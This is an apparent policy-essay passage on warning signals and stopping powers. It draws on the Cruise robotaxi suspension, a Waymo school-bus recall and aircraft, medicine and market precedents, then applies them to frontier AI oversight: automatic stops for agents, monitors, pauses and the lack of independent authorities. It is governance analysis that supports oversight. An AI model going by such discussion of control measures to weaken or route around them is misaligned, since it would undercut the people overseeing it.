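Self-driving cars are the closest of these technologies to frontier AI, because companies can change the cars' behavior overnight with new software. California requires companies that test them to report each collision within 10 days. It also requires a yearly count of *disengagements*, times when a test driver takes over or the system gives up control.

Disengagement counts are a poor way to compare companies. A company can lower its count by testing on quiet roads or by telling its drivers to intervene less often, and the count doesn't cover cars without a driver. In 2022 Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, reported only nine disengagements in about 863,000 miles of testing with drivers, and the next year California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road.

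In August 2023 the state allowed Cruise to run a paid service throughout San Francisco at all hours. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet while the department investigated, and Cruise agreed.

On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The agency said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety.

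According to the DMV, Cruise first showed it video that ended when the car stopped, and the DMV received the full recording only on 13 October. Cruise disputed this. Lawyers it hired later found that its staff had tried to play the full video for regulators, but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered and nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. The regulator therefore lacked the most important evidence for half of the 22 days between the crash and the suspension. Regulators of AI companies could easily lose time in the same way, since most of the records they need belong to the companies.

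The suspension had no end date. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars in November 2023 to change their software, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A company that loses public trust during a suspension may not recover, even if the regulator can lift the suspension.

Crash reports provide good evidence about minor collisions but not about deaths, which are rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than human drivers'. With 100 cars driving day and night, that would take more than 12 years, and new software could make the early miles irrelevant. Regulators therefore have to act on minor crashes and near misses, and they would have to do the same with AI.

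After a recall, it can be difficult to know whether the fix has worked. In December 2025 Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, recalled more than 3,000 cars because they might drive past stopped school buses. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update, which Waymo had already installed in November. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after the update. It had asked Waymo to stop driving at the hours when children travel to and from school, but Waymo had refused. This narrow precaution would have placed little burden on the company, but Texas law doesn't let cities regulate self-driving cars, so the people who saw the warning signs could not impose it.

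### What carries over to AI

In this table, reversibility refers to the harm that a warning is meant to prevent.

| Field | Speed of change | Quality of signal | Time from signal to action | Who can stop it | Reversibility | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock markets | Seconds | Exact for prices, poor for causes | Seconds | Exchanges, automatically | Partial: prices may recover, but not for those who had to sell | Low for 15 minutes, higher if the limit causes selling |
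| Medicines | Years | Noisy until studies follow | Months to years | Makers and regulators | Low for serious injuries | High for patients who need the drug |
| Aircraft | Years | Strong after a crash, but crashes are rare | A day to several months | National regulators | None for deaths | High: billions of dollars for a long grounding |
| Self-driving cars | Weeks, through new software | Good for minor crashes, poor for deaths | Days to weeks | Companies, state and federal regulators | None for deaths | Moderate, but possibly fatal to the company |
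| Biology | Years | Weak before an accident | Months | Funders, governments and scientists themselves | None if a dangerous organism spreads | Low to moderate: delayed research |
| Frontier AI | Months between models, minutes within an agent's run | Good for abilities that people test, poor for others | Minutes for a monitor, weeks for a pause | Mostly the developer | High for a blocked task, none for stolen or published weights | Low for a stopped task or short wait, high for a long halt |

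Automatic stops suit AI agents because, as in a stock market, harm can occur before people have time to confer, and a needless stop causes little disruption. A developer can end a run automatically and have staff investigate afterwards. Decisions to hold back a model or halt training are more like decisions to ground an aircraft. The evidence is mixed, the disruption is great and there is usually time to think, so a fixed numerical rule would often be wrong.

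Automatic stops also need several levels with room between them. China's experience is a good reason to make the first stop short and to set its trigger well away from that of the most severe stop. The MAX case is also a reason to prepare intermediate options, because officials who can only do nothing or stop everything are likely to wait too long.

Aviation also has several authorities that can act independently, an advantage frontier AI mostly lacks. China and the European Union grounded the Boeing 737 MAX while the FAA was still defending it. If OpenAI or Anthropic misjudges a model that it uses only internally, no second authority has both the evidence and the power to stop the work, and embedded evaluators have only some of the evidence.

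Methods that depend on a stable product carry over least well to AI. Every Boeing 737 MAX shared the same design, so one set of repairs fixed the whole fleet, and a drug's safety record still applies years later. AI models, however, are soon replaced. Developers could borrow from the FDA's change-control plans by stating before an update which old safety results will still count and which tests they must repeat.
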